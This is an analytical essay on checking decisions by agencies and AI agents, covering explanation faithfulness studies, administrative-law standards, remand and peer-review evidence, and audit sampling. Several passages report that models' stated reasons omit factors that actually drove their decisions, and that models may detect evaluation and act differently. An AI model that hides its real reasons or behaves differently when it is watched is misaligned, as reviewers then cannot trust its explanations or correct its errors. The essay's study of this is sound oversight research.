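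Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unmentioned influences in more ordinary decisions. They had seven models screen job applicants, decide on loans and admit students to university. The models saw each application in two versions that differed in one attribute. A model may change its answer by chance, so one reversal proves little. The researchers therefore compared the number of applications that a model approved only in the first version, n₁, with the number it approved only in the second, n₂. If the attribute has no effect, these should be about equal. Out of n applications, the size of the effect is

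(n₁ − n₂)/n.

Over 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured minority faiths by 3.7 percentage points, or about 90 extra approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In the main tests, the unmentioned effects of gender all favoured women, and those of race or ethnicity all favoured minorities. Most effects were between two and six percentage points.

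The method can produce errors because changing one attribute can accidentally change others. The researchers discarded 42% of the attributes they had planned to test because of such problems. An unmentioned influence may also be legitimate. But when the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants, the method detected 34 of 40 such biases.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide evidence on the other side. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help people predict what a model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models to decide and explain cases such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer when one or two details were different, first without the explanation and then with it. If A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and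 A₁ the accuracy with it, the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers is

(A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, it provides 30% of the possible improvement. The measured share was between 11% and 37%. Models' explanations of their own answers were also slightly more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about how it decides.

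However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and wrote that it would avoid active intervention because the numbers were equal. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve.

These results are compatible. Explanations can improve predictions on average even if some of them omit the factor that decided the case. People can therefore learn something about a model's general behavior from its explanations, but a reviewer judging a single refusal cannot tell whether the explanation for it is misleading.

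Demanding better-organized reasons may not help. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten older models to edit a text just enough to change their own verdict on it. Larger models did this better. When the models were first asked for their main reason, their edits more closely matched the evidence people had marked as important but changed the verdict less often. Looking inside the model is not yet a reliable alternative. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that tools for examining one model's internal workings added nothing to what could be learned from its transcripts.

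An explanation may accurately describe how a model reached its answer even though the reasoning was mistaken. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. Faithfulness is still useful to a reviewer, because she can find the mistake only if the explanation includes it.

### What agencies would have to show

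Legal scholars disagree about what a government agency must do to satisfy the arbitrary-and-capricious standard when it relies on AI. Coglianese thinks EPA could not lawfully lower the ozone limit just by citing ChatGPT's recommendation. The agency would need a record showing that officials had studied the health evidence, considered other limits and explained their choice.

He is much more favourable to tools that an agency has tested on a narrow, repeated task. If a tool demonstrably does the task better than people, he thinks that the agency may rely on it and that refusing to use it would probably be arbitrary. This argument does not extend to the ozone limit. EPA basically sets one national standard per pollutant, so nobody can count how often ChatGPT gets such standards right.

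*Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, questions whether testing is enough even for narrow tools. It accepts that an agency could probably satisfy a court with data on how it designed, trained and tested a model. But a carefully designed model can still produce irrational results. The note illustrates this with three imaginary rules:

- The Securities and Exchange Commission's model finds that companies making a certain kind of loan often break the rules. Staff confirm the pattern from past cases, and the agency requires those companies to disclose more.
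- The Food and Drug Administration's model predicts that drugs with a certain combination of features will harm children. Nobody knows why, and past data cannot confirm it, but the model has predicted side effects well before. The agency requires extra testing of such drugs.
- The Social Security Administration's model approves strong disability claims and delays weak ones. It was as accurate as people in tests, but it might later start delaying everyone called Daniel.

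The first rule raises no new problem because staff can justify it without the model. For the second, a court could check that the model's inputs included every factor the law requires, but not whether the model gave each of them any weight. The model might also have inferred a forbidden factor from the others. The third rule shows why tests before a rule takes effect may not be enough. The note suggests that agencies publish regular reports on a model's errors and decisions, and that people be able to challenge the model's continued use.

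Officials can also be irrational in ways that no prior test reveals. According to the note, however, officials know they may have to explain themselves, and an honest one would notice something wrong with delaying only Daniels. This argument is reasonable for isolated absurdities but weaker for ordinary bias, which officials may not notice in themselves. An agency can prevent some of the drift by keeping the same version of the model, though the claims people submit may still change.

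The note also argues against deferring to an agency just because it used a complicated tool. Courts defer on predictions at the frontiers of science because the questions are hard and the agency knows the subject. Neither reason applies when software extracts the date of a claimant's last medical appointment, which anyone can look up in the file.

*Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by Ascher and Lewis, proposes two requirements. First, an agency must explain how it chose the model, what prompts it used, how it validated the results and why it considers them reliable. Courts already expect something similar from agencies that use mathematical models. Second, people must actually deliberate, because the law requires agencies to consider the relevant evidence and public comments. DOGE had proposed giving a person 12 minutes to review each AI-written proposal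 to repeal a regulation. Ascher and Lewis think an agency that merely approved such proposals would risk a court finding its reasons contrived, as in the census case.

The first requirement would be easier to enforce, because prompts and test results leave records, whereas courts normally presume that an official considered what he signed. More time for review would not solve this problem, since an official could spend hours editing a model's reasons without asking whether another conclusion was better supported.

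An official who awards a government contract often has to decide whether a better proposal is worth its higher price. Federal rules let her use other people's analyses but require the decision to represent her own "independent judgment", with documented reasons for any trade-off. In *Abdicated Judgment*, Tillipman imagines an official, short of staff and time, who adopts a fifty-page AI report full of ratings and comparisons. The record looks thorough, but it does not explain why the winner's strengths justified the extra cost.

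Officials have always relied on teams of evaluators without fully reconstructing their reasoning. Tillipman argues that software is different because officials can question evaluators and ask them to reconsider, whereas a vendor's licence may prevent officials from examining how its software weighed the proposals. She wants agencies to buy tools that give readable reasons for their conclusions, tied to the contract's criteria and the content of the proposals. Such reasons would make the report easier to check against the proposals, but they would not show what determined the ratings, because models are good at producing reasons like these whatever the ratings were based on. Agencies would learn more about what determined the ratings if they had the right to rerun the software on altered proposals.

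In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude propose three factors for deciding how closely courts should review agencies' use of AI. Courts should look more closely when Congress has left an agency broad choices about values, when AI does substantive work such as drafting a rule, and when the subject affects people's rights or safety. The first factor partly reverses normal practice, since agencies usually get more deference when their powers are broad. Orbea and Froude reason that Congress entrusted those choices to the agency, and that a model has no experience or moral beliefs with which to make them.

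Their second factor is harder to apply than it looks. They treat summarizing documents as a relatively safe use because officials can check the summary. But if a summary of the tenant's file omits her employer's letter, an official who relies on it may never learn that the letter exists. Ascher and Lewis cite a court's warning that an agency may fail to consider public comments if it depends on "severely skewed" staff summaries, and a model's summary could be skewed in the same way.

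### Opaque officials and opaque models

Arvind Salem argues in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) that courts already face a version of this problem with human officials. The Clean Air Act forbids EPA to consider costs when it sets air quality standards, but officials may do so anyway, perhaps unconsciously, and then write a lawful explanation. Because courts cannot observe how officials actually reasoned, they scrutinize the agency's procedures instead.

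Salem thinks courts should hesitate to extend this compromise to AI, for two reasons. Courts accept it for officials because somebody has to make the decision, but an agency can choose not to use AI. Officials also work under safeguards that encourage honesty. They swear an oath, civil service and whistleblower laws protect them if they speak frankly, and transparency laws can expose what they write.

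The argument about safeguards is the stronger one. Procedure is better evidence of genuine reasoning when those who fake it risk their careers if exposed, and a model doesn't face that risk. But the safeguards still cover the staff who choose a model, write its prompts and adopt its output. In the humanities grants case, emails and sworn testimony revealed how ChatGPT had been used. The argument from necessity is less convincing because an agency that gives up AI must rely on people instead, and whether that is better depends on how often people and AI are each wrong, and why.

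Salem's comparison also leaves out that models can be tested in ways officials can't. An agency can rerun a model's decision thousands of times with one consideration removed, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, but nobody could have rerun Ross's first week in office that way to see whether he still wanted the citizenship question. Courts should therefore not accept procedure as a stand-in for a model's reasoning when they can ask for direct evidence of what affects its decisions.

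That evidence has limits. A tester can find only the influences she thinks to look for, and to rerun a decision she needs the same version of the model, with the same instructions and documents. An agent is harder to rerun than a model that makes a single decision, because the websites and databases it consulted may have changed. Mayne and colleagues also saw occasional signs that models detected that they were being evaluated, and such a model might behave differently in real use.

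### Evidence to use instead of stated reasons

Three kinds of evidence could replace trust in an agent's stated reasons: validation results, reruns with one fact changed, and an independent decision from the same record. For the rent grants, the city could start by validating the agent on several hundred past applications that caseworkers had carefully decided. This would show how often the agent refuses eligible tenants and whether it makes more mistakes with some groups than others, but not whether it was wrong to refuse this tenant.

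Rerunning an applicant's case with one detail changed would show whether that detail affected the agent's decision. If the agent refuses her in 46 of 50 runs with her employer's letter in the file and in 47 of 50 without it, the letter has almost no effect, even if the agent writes that it considered the letter carefully. If the agent refuses her in only 20 of 50 runs when she has a different surname, her surname affects the decision, even though the agent never mentions it in its explanations. Neither result would establish whether she qualifies.

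To check whether the agent was right to refuse the grant, a caseworker who has not seen its reasons could decide the case from the file and the rules. She would subtract the back pay and approve the grant. The agent's reasons would not affect her decision, but a letter missing from the file would mislead her too.

The available evidence varies with the decision. The staff's own analysis of past cases can support the hypothetical securities rule, but nobody can independently derive the drug rule. The Food and Drug Administration would have to rely on the model's past accuracy and on tests of what changes its predictions, and it should say so instead of publishing a medical explanation that the model wrote afterwards. ChatGPT has no such track record for the ozone limit, and rerunning it would show only what changes its answers. Officials would have to compare the health effects of different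 limits themselves.

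## Whether reviewing procedure improves decisions

When a reviewer sends a decision back because its reasons are inadequate, the second decision may be better. Officials who expect review may also decide more carefully. But an agency can repeat its decision with a better explanation, as the SEC did after *Chenery*, and officials can learn to satisfy reviewers without getting more decisions right. Researchers have looked for these effects in courts, inside agencies and in experiments on individual judgment.

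### What agencies do after a remand

Administrative lawyers generally assume that agencies change course when a court rules against them. Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, tested this by examining what agencies did after appeals courts sent cases back. Elliott reported in a published discussion, *Administrative Law Symposium* (Pierce, Elliott and colleagues, 1989), that the agency reassessed its decision and made a major change in about 35–40% of these cases. He and Schuck looked for other explanations of the changes and found none.

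Elliott credited "the second look" rather than the hard look. If he is right, how closely judges read the record may matter little, and asking agencies to reconsider a random selection of decisions might do nearly as much good. The study cannot show whether he is right, because it included only decisions that judges had found fault with. It also counts major changes whether or not they are improvements, so an agency that drops a good rule because a new president dislikes it would be counted.

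Glicksman and Hammond (2017), in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, hypothesize from three case studies that agencies have almost as much freedom after a remand as before, unless the court gives a specific order. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that EPA had wrongly ignored costs when it decided to regulate toxic emissions from power plants. EPA reached the same decision again early the next year, using cost figures already in its record.

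Remands seem to do more for people facing deportation. For *Remand and Dialogue*, Walker (2021) obtained the immigration authorities' later decisions in 213 cases that courts had sent back. In 108 of them (50.7%), the immigrant won at least some of the relief originally sought. Another 44 (20.7%) lost, including nine who had failed to appear. Most of the rest ended without a ruling either way or were still pending. The median wait was 1.6 years and the longest was 9.2.

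Walker concludes that judges worry too much about agencies finding a new reason to refuse. But 92.5% of these immigrants had lawyers, and a court had already found something wrong with each decision, so their cases are not typical. Their circumstances may also have changed while they waited. The figures do not show how many won because the first decision was mistaken.

Data on veterans' benefits do separate these explanations. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over disability payments, and a specialist court reviews its decisions. *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review* (Ridgway and Ames, 2018) reports that the court remands, or sends back, almost 80% of cases, about four-fifths of them because the Board gave inadequate reasons. It also reports that veterans eventually won 92 (41%) of 225 issues remanded in early 2011, but that 60 of these grants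 relied on evidence added after the remand. The Board changed its mind on the existing evidence for only 32 issues (14%).

The remands may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the file open to new evidence. Many veterans first get a lawyer when they go to court, so a remand is the lawyer's first chance to add evidence. More recent figures also suggest that new evidence matters. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* reports that about half of "supplemental claims", which let veterans submit new evidence, succeed at least in part.

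Ridgway and Ames found that the Board's grant rate stayed between 12% and 15% of issues every year from 2005 to 2016, despite years of criticism from the court. Their figures exclude decisions that merely reopened a claim. The Board did begin sending many more claims back to regional offices for further evidence. Some veterans won there and never returned to the Board, so its grant rate understates any benefit from the court's criticism. A constant grant rate also doesn't prove that the quality of decisions stayed constant, because the Board could have granted the same share of claims while choosing better among them.

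### Which judges do the reviewing

A remand is also weak evidence of a bad decision if the outcome depends on which judge reviewed the case. In fiscal year 2016, one judge on the veterans court upheld the Board on 19.5% of issues and another on 51.8%. If the two received similar cases, they would have disagreed about whether to uphold the Board on at least 32% of issues. The Board could hardly learn what counts as an adequate reason from such inconsistent rulings.

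Some of the variation in the ordinary appeals courts is political. Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, studied judges' votes on whether decisions by EPA and the National Labor Relations Board were arbitrary. The votes split along party lines, as in the 2007 study that Bolinder cites, and the split was wider when all three judges on a panel were from the same party. Politics did not dominate the votes, but Miles and Sunstein have "grave doubts" that hard-look review works as a neutral safeguard, and they suggest softening it.

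Strauss replies that they may have mistaken the setting where judges' politics shows up for its cause. Judges with strong views would still have them under a gentler test. The effect of panels suggests another remedy, mixing reviewers with different biases. But the votes alone cannot show which judges were right. A judge who rejects conservative decisions more often than her colleagues do may be biased, or she may be noticing faults they overlook.

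Changing the standard courts use to review agency decisions may have less effect than lawyers expect. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, examined about 500,000 cases and found no consistent link between how much deference the law required courts to give and how often agencies won. Deference may still matter, because agencies may make bolder decisions when they expect it and opponents may bring only their best cases. The share of wins can then stay the same while the decisions change.

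### Decisions that never reach a court

In the 1989 discussion, Sunstein argued that review has its largest effects on the many decisions nobody appeals. Once an agency knows that a court may demand its analysis, he said, it is more likely to analyse the problem before choosing an answer. A questioner asked why the agency would not choose the answer first and then write a more careful analysis to support it. Sunstein replied that people who have to analyse a problem often come to think about it differently, though he agreed that somebody should study how often this happens.

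A former EPA employee in the audience supported him. In the early 1970s, he recalled, the agency's engineers sent its lawyers shoddy proposals, some with bad arithmetic. After a court ruling in 1972, the lawyers could refuse to defend a rule until the engineers corrected it. But Elliott, a former D.C. Circuit clerk, thought that judges and clerks had not examined the facts deeply, and he expected agencies to respond better to criticism from a board of outside scientists.

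Officials pay attention to the cases they lose. In interviews that Walker draws on, officials from the appeal bodies of a dozen federal agencies said they discuss remands at meetings and use them in training. But courts issue only about 5,000 immigration decisions a year, compared with the agency's nearly 300,000. Fragomen's *New Study Reveals Surprising Data on Certain Immigration Appeals* describes research by David Hausman, who found that in some immigration courts the chance of deportation varies by up to 40 percentage points depending on the judge. Appeals do not even out these differences, because the cases that people appeal are few and unrepresentative. More than half of immigrants with lawyers appeal when they lose, compared with 3% of those without.

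In *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, Wagner found that courts had reviewed only 8% of the EPA's 90 rules on toxic air pollution. The threat of a lawsuit may have influenced the others, but such threats come mostly from those who can afford to sue, so they may make the rules more favorable to industry.

### Does review slow agencies down?

Even if review improves the rules that agencies make, it may prevent them from making others. McGarity (1992) argues in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* that the once simple process of notice and comment has become rigid, or "ossified". Presidents and Congress added analytical requirements, and agencies prepared each rule with great care for "hard look" review in court. McGarity warns that agencies have begun to avoid the process by setting policy in ways that give the public less say.

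Jason and Susan Yackee looked for this effect in data on how many rules agencies issue and how fast. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, which covers all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, largely contradicts McGarity. Agencies issued many rules fairly quickly, and procedural constraints seemed to speed them up, although the speedup faded or reversed for proposals that had been pending a long time. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), the Yackees studied the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990 and found only weak evidence of a serious or widespread problem. According to Jotwell, Bill Jordan had earlier studied 71 cases in which courts sent rules back and concluded that review had not significantly impeded the agencies' policy goals.

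Richard Pierce disputes this in his reply, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, arguing that the people who know agencies best overwhelmingly regard delay as a serious problem. Their opinions are not a measurement, but the Yackees' count of finished rules also omits rules that an agency abandoned or never proposed, and it gives a routine rule the same weight as a national air quality standard. Procedure could delay the few most important rules without affecting the average rule.

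### Quality review for judges and peer review for inspectors

Agencies can also check their own decisions before releasing them. For nearly 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for "quality review". Staff lawyers read each draft, and if they found a legal error they wrote a memo so that the judge could correct it. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and lose fewer cases in court.

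Drafts were selected for review at random, so the reviewed drafts should have been no better or worse than the others to begin with, which made this a natural experiment. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues compared the two groups using data on nearly 600,000 cases and found that review did not measurably reduce appeals or reversals. One of the researchers, David Ames, had been head of the review office, according to an account of the research published by SIEPR, a Stanford institute.

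The Board nevertheless claimed 94% accuracy for 2018, a year in which its output rose from 52,661 decisions to 85,288 (Ho and Marcus 2019, *When the VA Misrepresents Performance, Veterans Suffer*). The court's high remand rate does not by itself refute that claim. An error rate of 6% would mean about 5,100 wrong decisions, and if veterans appealed mainly those, the court could remand many of the cases it heard even if most Board decisions were correct. The comparison of randomly chosen drafts avoids this problem, and it shows that passing quality review did not noticeably improve a decision's chances on appeal.

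Ho and colleagues think the programme was probably ineffective by design, because reporting high accuracy conflicted with correcting errors. Recording more errors made the Board look worse, so it had a reason to count only a narrow class of them. A judge's decision could therefore pass review even if the court would send it back. GAO later found that the Board still defined the errors it checked for in random samples and had not fully assessed the causes of common ones.

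Every judge in the experiment knew that any draft might be selected for review, which could have made them all more careful. Comparing reviewed and unreviewed drafts cannot detect this effect, because it would be present in both groups.

A trial among food-safety inspectors in and around Seattle had a better result. Ho's *Does Peer Review Work?* describes how the county's health department randomly assigned half of its inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, they spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading inspections, but each scored the violations independently. Inspectors looking at the same kitchen disagreed about 60% of the time. The department used these disagreements to find the rules that confused people most and to train inspectors in them.

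Across more than 28,000 solo inspections by both groups, inspectors in the peer review group cited 17–19% more violations than the others. According to Stanford Lawyer, the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so inspectors became more consistent with each other.

The two programmes differed in several ways that could explain the results:

| | Veterans' Board | Food inspectors |
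|---|---|---|
| **What the reviewer saw** | The judge's finished draft | The same kitchen, before comparing scores |
| **Reviewer** | A staff lawyer checking a judge | A colleague with the same job |
| **Use of the findings** | A memo about one case and a reported accuracy rate | Training on the rules that people applied differently |
| **Reason to hide errors** | Errors lowered the reported accuracy | Disagreements were the purpose of the exercise |

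No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. The measures of success also differed, since the Board had to satisfy a court whose judges disagreed widely, while the inspectors only had to agree with each other. Inspectors can agree and be wrong, and citing more violations is an improvement only if the violations are real. Many probably were, because the lenient inspectors started to cite things that their colleagues had been seeing in the same kitchens.

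### Accountability for reasoning and for results

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, 1999) reviewed psychology experiments on how people think when they know they will have to justify themselves. People were most likely to think self-critically if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain it to someone whose views they did not know. It also helped if that person was well informed, cared about accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and was interested in how they had reasoned rather than in a particular result. People tended to adopt their audience's view if they knew it, and to defend their own choice if they had already committed to it.

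Judicial review meets some of these conditions. An agency knows in advance that it may have to explain itself, and it does not know which judges it will get. But the judges may understand little of the subject. The agency has also publicly committed to its decision by the time it hears their criticism, so it is rather surprising that agencies reversed themselves as often as Schuck and Elliott found.

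In several experiments, making people accountable for their reasoning led to better judgments than making them accountable for results. For example, people who expected to justify how they had decided were less likely to put more money into a failing choice. But more thought did not always help. When people predicted a student's grades, accountability led them to give more weight to irrelevant details about the student.

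In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. All three accountable groups forecast better than the group with no accountability. People accountable for accuracy forecast better than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, those accountable for reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, so people who read what they wrote made better forecasts. People accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for reasoning and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for accuracy.

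The difference from the earlier experiments may arise because people in a tournament regularly find out the right answers, while someone accountable for results in a short experiment has no time to learn from them. An official who sets a pollution limit may never learn whether another limit would have been better, so there may be little to judge her on except her reasoning.

### Bagley's criticism of procedure

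The law professor Nicholas Bagley argues in "The Procedure Fetish" (*Michigan Law Review*, 2019) that American lawyers trust procedure too much. Lawyers usually defend procedure by saying that it makes unelected agencies legitimate and keeps special interests from controlling them. Bagley answers that the public also judges an agency by whether it does its job, which extra procedure can prevent. Procedures open to everybody also tend to favour organizations that can afford lawyers and long written comments. And because procedure mostly burdens action, it protects the status quo even when the status quo is bad.

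Wagner's findings on lawsuits fit the second point. The third point depends partly on the dispute about delay, since the Yackees' data give it little support. Defenders of procedure can also point out that it restrains officials who want to dismantle programmes. In *State Farm*, an agency had withdrawn a safety rule, and the duty to produce a record exposed how DOGE had cancelled the humanities grants. Gillian Metzger, whom Walker quotes, adds that making agencies explain themselves helps Congress and the President supervise them.

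These replies show that some procedures are worth having, which Bagley accepts. He objects that lawyers add new ones without asking whether they work. In Notice & Comment's *Physician, Review Thyself!*, he welcomed the Seattle trial of peer review. Peer review is itself an extra procedure, but the county tested it on half of its staff first.

### When explanations cost almost nothing

Demanding an explanation could help a court even if the judges cannot understand it. In *A Costly Signaling Theory of "Hard Look" Judicial Review* (2006), the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson models an agency that knows more than the court about a rule's value. Writing a thorough explanation takes a lot of staff time, so the agency will do it only for rules that matter to it. The court can therefore infer from the effort alone that the rule matters to the agency.

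Suppose that an agency is considering 100 rules. Thirty would do a lot of good and are worth 10 units each to the agency, while the other 70 are worth only 2. A thorough explanation costs c units, and the court upholds a rule only if it has one. The agency explains a rule when its value exceeds c:

- If c is 5, the agency explains the 30 valuable rules and drops the rest, so every rule that the court upholds is valuable.
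- If c is 12, it explains none, and the country loses the 30 valuable rules. This is McGarity's fear.
- If AI reduces c to 0.1, it explains all 100, and only 30% of the rules that the court upholds are valuable.

In the last case, a thorough explanation is equally likely for a valuable rule and a minor one, so the apparent effort behind it is not evidence of the rule's value. A court that asked for longer explanations would only get more text. The content could still be informative, but judges would have to understand it, which they didn't need to do when they could rely on the signal.

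The model assumes the agency wants roughly what the court wants. Officials can also work hard on a bad rule because an industry or a president wants it, and then their effort is a misleading sign of the rule's quality, even without AI.

AI can describe a clinical trial in seconds, but somebody still has to run the trial to produce the evidence. Specific claims are also risky for an agency whose analysis is poor, because opponents can check them. Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, in *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, found some evidence of this in the economic analyses that agencies prepare for important rules. Better analysis was associated with a lower chance that a court would later annul the rule, but only if the agency had explained how it used the analysis. That explanation also seemed to invite closer scrutiny, so agencies with weak analyses did better when they didn't give one.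 This is a correlation, and careful agencies may differ in other ways, but it suggests that reviewers should give more weight to reasons that would be easy to disprove if they were false, and pay little attention to length.

### From officials to AI agents

Review seems to have changed outcomes most when somebody judged the case afresh or had new evidence, as the inspectors and many of the veterans did. It changed little when a reviewer only looked for faults in a finished draft and the organization benefited from finding few. The inspectors also learned from their disagreements. These comparisons are between very different institutions, so they only suggest what to test elsewhere.

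The finding about a second look may not apply to AI agents. When a court sends a rule back to an agency, different officials may handle it, perhaps under a new president. An AI agent that receives the same file again is likely to make the same mistake. If it also receives the reviewer's criticism, it may reconsider, or keep its answer and write reasons that meet the criticism, which takes very little compute. Sending the case to a person or a different model would be closer to a real second look.

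Experiments on accountability depend on people wanting to look competent, and an agent may not have a similar motive. Officials can learn from a remand when they hear about it at a meeting, but an agent will treat the next case the same way unless somebody changes its instructions, training or tools. That change, whether good or bad, can affect every later case at once, whereas Seattle had to train its inspectors over many weeks.

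The lesson from the veterans' Board applies more directly, because the organization itself had the conflict of interest. A company that advertises how often its agent passes review has the same reason as the Board to define errors narrowly. If it also adjusts the agent until more decisions pass, the agent may pass review more often without making better decisions.

Independent comparison should also work for AI agents, since it does not depend on the agent's motives. If a caseworker decides some rent applications without seeing the agent's answers, the city can use the cases where the two disagree to find unclear rules. The city could also test whether review helps by sending a random tenth of the agent's draft refusals to a caseworker before notifying the tenants. It would then have to check a sample of final decisions from both the reviewed and unreviewed groups, including decisions that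 nobody had challenged. Comparing how often tenants in each group win an appeal would not be enough, because many people with good claims never appeal.

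## Checking results directly

The most direct way to find out whether a decision was right is to check the decision itself, regardless of who made it. Mathematics is the clearest case. Lean, a widely used proof-checking program, tests each step of a formally written proof against fixed rules of logic. If every step follows, the theorem follows from its axioms. The result doesn't depend on whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof, or whether anyone gave them permission to write it.

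In 2026 an AI system at OpenAI produced a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use theories of this kind to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, but nobody had proved that such a theory is mathematically sound. Five physicists formed a committee to examine the result. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced", since a computer can check that the proof is valid. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. In a statement three weeks earlier, Douglas and colleagues had described this work as checking that the definitions and problem statements match the standard ones.

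A proof can be valid even though the statement it proves leaves out a requirement. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts a list of names, and somebody writes the formal statement "the output is in alphabetical order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The statement should also require the output to contain the same names as the input. Lean cannot supply that requirement, so a person who knows what the company wants has to check the statement.

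Proof checking is thus close to a perfect procedure in Rawls's sense, but only for testing whether a statement follows from the axioms. The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit earlier work, which no proof checker would have detected.

### Four conditions

Most decisions are harder to check than a proof. Judging them by their results works well if people agree on what counts as right, if the result becomes visible soon enough to act on, and if checking costs little enough to bear. When the check comes after the decision, it must also be possible to undo the harm. Four decisions that an AI agent might make or recommend meet these conditions to very different degrees:

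| | Agreed standard | Visible soon enough | Bearable cost | Harm can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code change** | Mostly, if there is a specification | Minutes for many faults, years for some security holes | Yes, since software can run the tests | Usually, though not if data leaks |
| **Benefit refusal** | Mostly, in the eligibility rules | Only if somebody decides the case again | Yes, for a sample | Partly: the city can pay arrears but cannot reverse an eviction |
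| **Hiring choice** | Weak, since managers disagree about good work | Months for people hired, never for people rejected | High | Partly |
| **Military strike** | Disputed | Damage within hours, the identity of the dead perhaps never | High, and often dangerous | No |

Among the decisions AI agents make, code changes come closest to proofs in how directly their results can be checked. If a change breaks something, a test can often reveal that within minutes, and the developer can restore the old version.

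Waiting reveals only some of the errors in benefit refusals and hiring choices. A firm can see how the people it hired turned out, but not how the people it rejected would have done. An eligible tenant who loses her rent grant and does not appeal looks the same in the city's data as an ineligible one. A caseworker can check the refusal by applying the rules to the file again, but a firm has no such rules for hiring. It could hire some of the people its agent wanted to reject and see how they do, but that is slow and expensive.

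A review after a strike cannot help the people who were killed. It can only improve future decisions. The result also may not show whether the decision was right. Under the law of armed conflict, commanders are judged by the information reasonably available to them at the time, and civilians may have entered a building too late for anyone to have known. A reviewer who looked only at the damage would sometimes blame a careful commander or excuse a reckless one who was lucky.

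### Deciding a random sample again

When errors would otherwise go unnoticed, an organization can pick some decisions at random and have a competent person decide them again without seeing the first answer. Another person then investigates the cases where the two answers differ. The selection has to be random because the cases that people complain about are unrepresentative.

Suppose the second look at 300 decisions finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be

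(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

For p = 1%, this is about 4.9%. An error rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so the organization can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, a clean sample of n decisions puts the error rate below about 3/n.

The calculation assumes the second decision is always right. If the person deciding again misses half of the errors, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 2%.

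A rate below 1% may still be too high. If 1 decision in 10,000 is a disaster, a random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing none of them. The organization would need to redo about 30,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Reviewers should therefore check a larger share of the decisions where an error would do more harm. For example, an agent might make 10,000 payments in a month, 9,900 of them for less than $1,000 and 100 for $50,000 each. If a random sample of 300 contains no errors, that is still consistent with almost 100 wrong payments across the whole month. If nearly all of those were large, close to $5 million could have been paid wrongly. With the same number of checks, the firm could review all 100 large payments and a random 200 of the small ones. If it found no errors, up to about 147 small payments could still be wrong, but they would total less than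 $147,000.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment fraud cases show how much a second decision can reveal. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system, MiDAS, to identify fraudulent benefit claims and impose penalties. According to an explainer by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the agency was under financial pressure after the recession. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and the state's auditor had found that it may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years.

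The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide cases alone in August 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that a first review of some of the cases found 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, and that a member of Congress then called for a review of them all. According to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), staff re-examined 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. They reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made by itself and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone on to an investigator.

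The lower figure suggests that investigators helped, though the computer may have sent them different kinds of cases. Even so, a person had been involved in nearly 10,000 findings that were overturned on review.

Appeals had revealed few of these errors. People had contested only 4,955 of the period's fraud findings through to a decision, about 7% of the total, so an agency that relied on appeals would not have checked the other 93%.

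The reasons for the reversals show what kind of second decision was needed. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, gives the reasons for cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaged over 13 weeks, his wages come to $500 a week, so he appears to have been working while he claimed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method.

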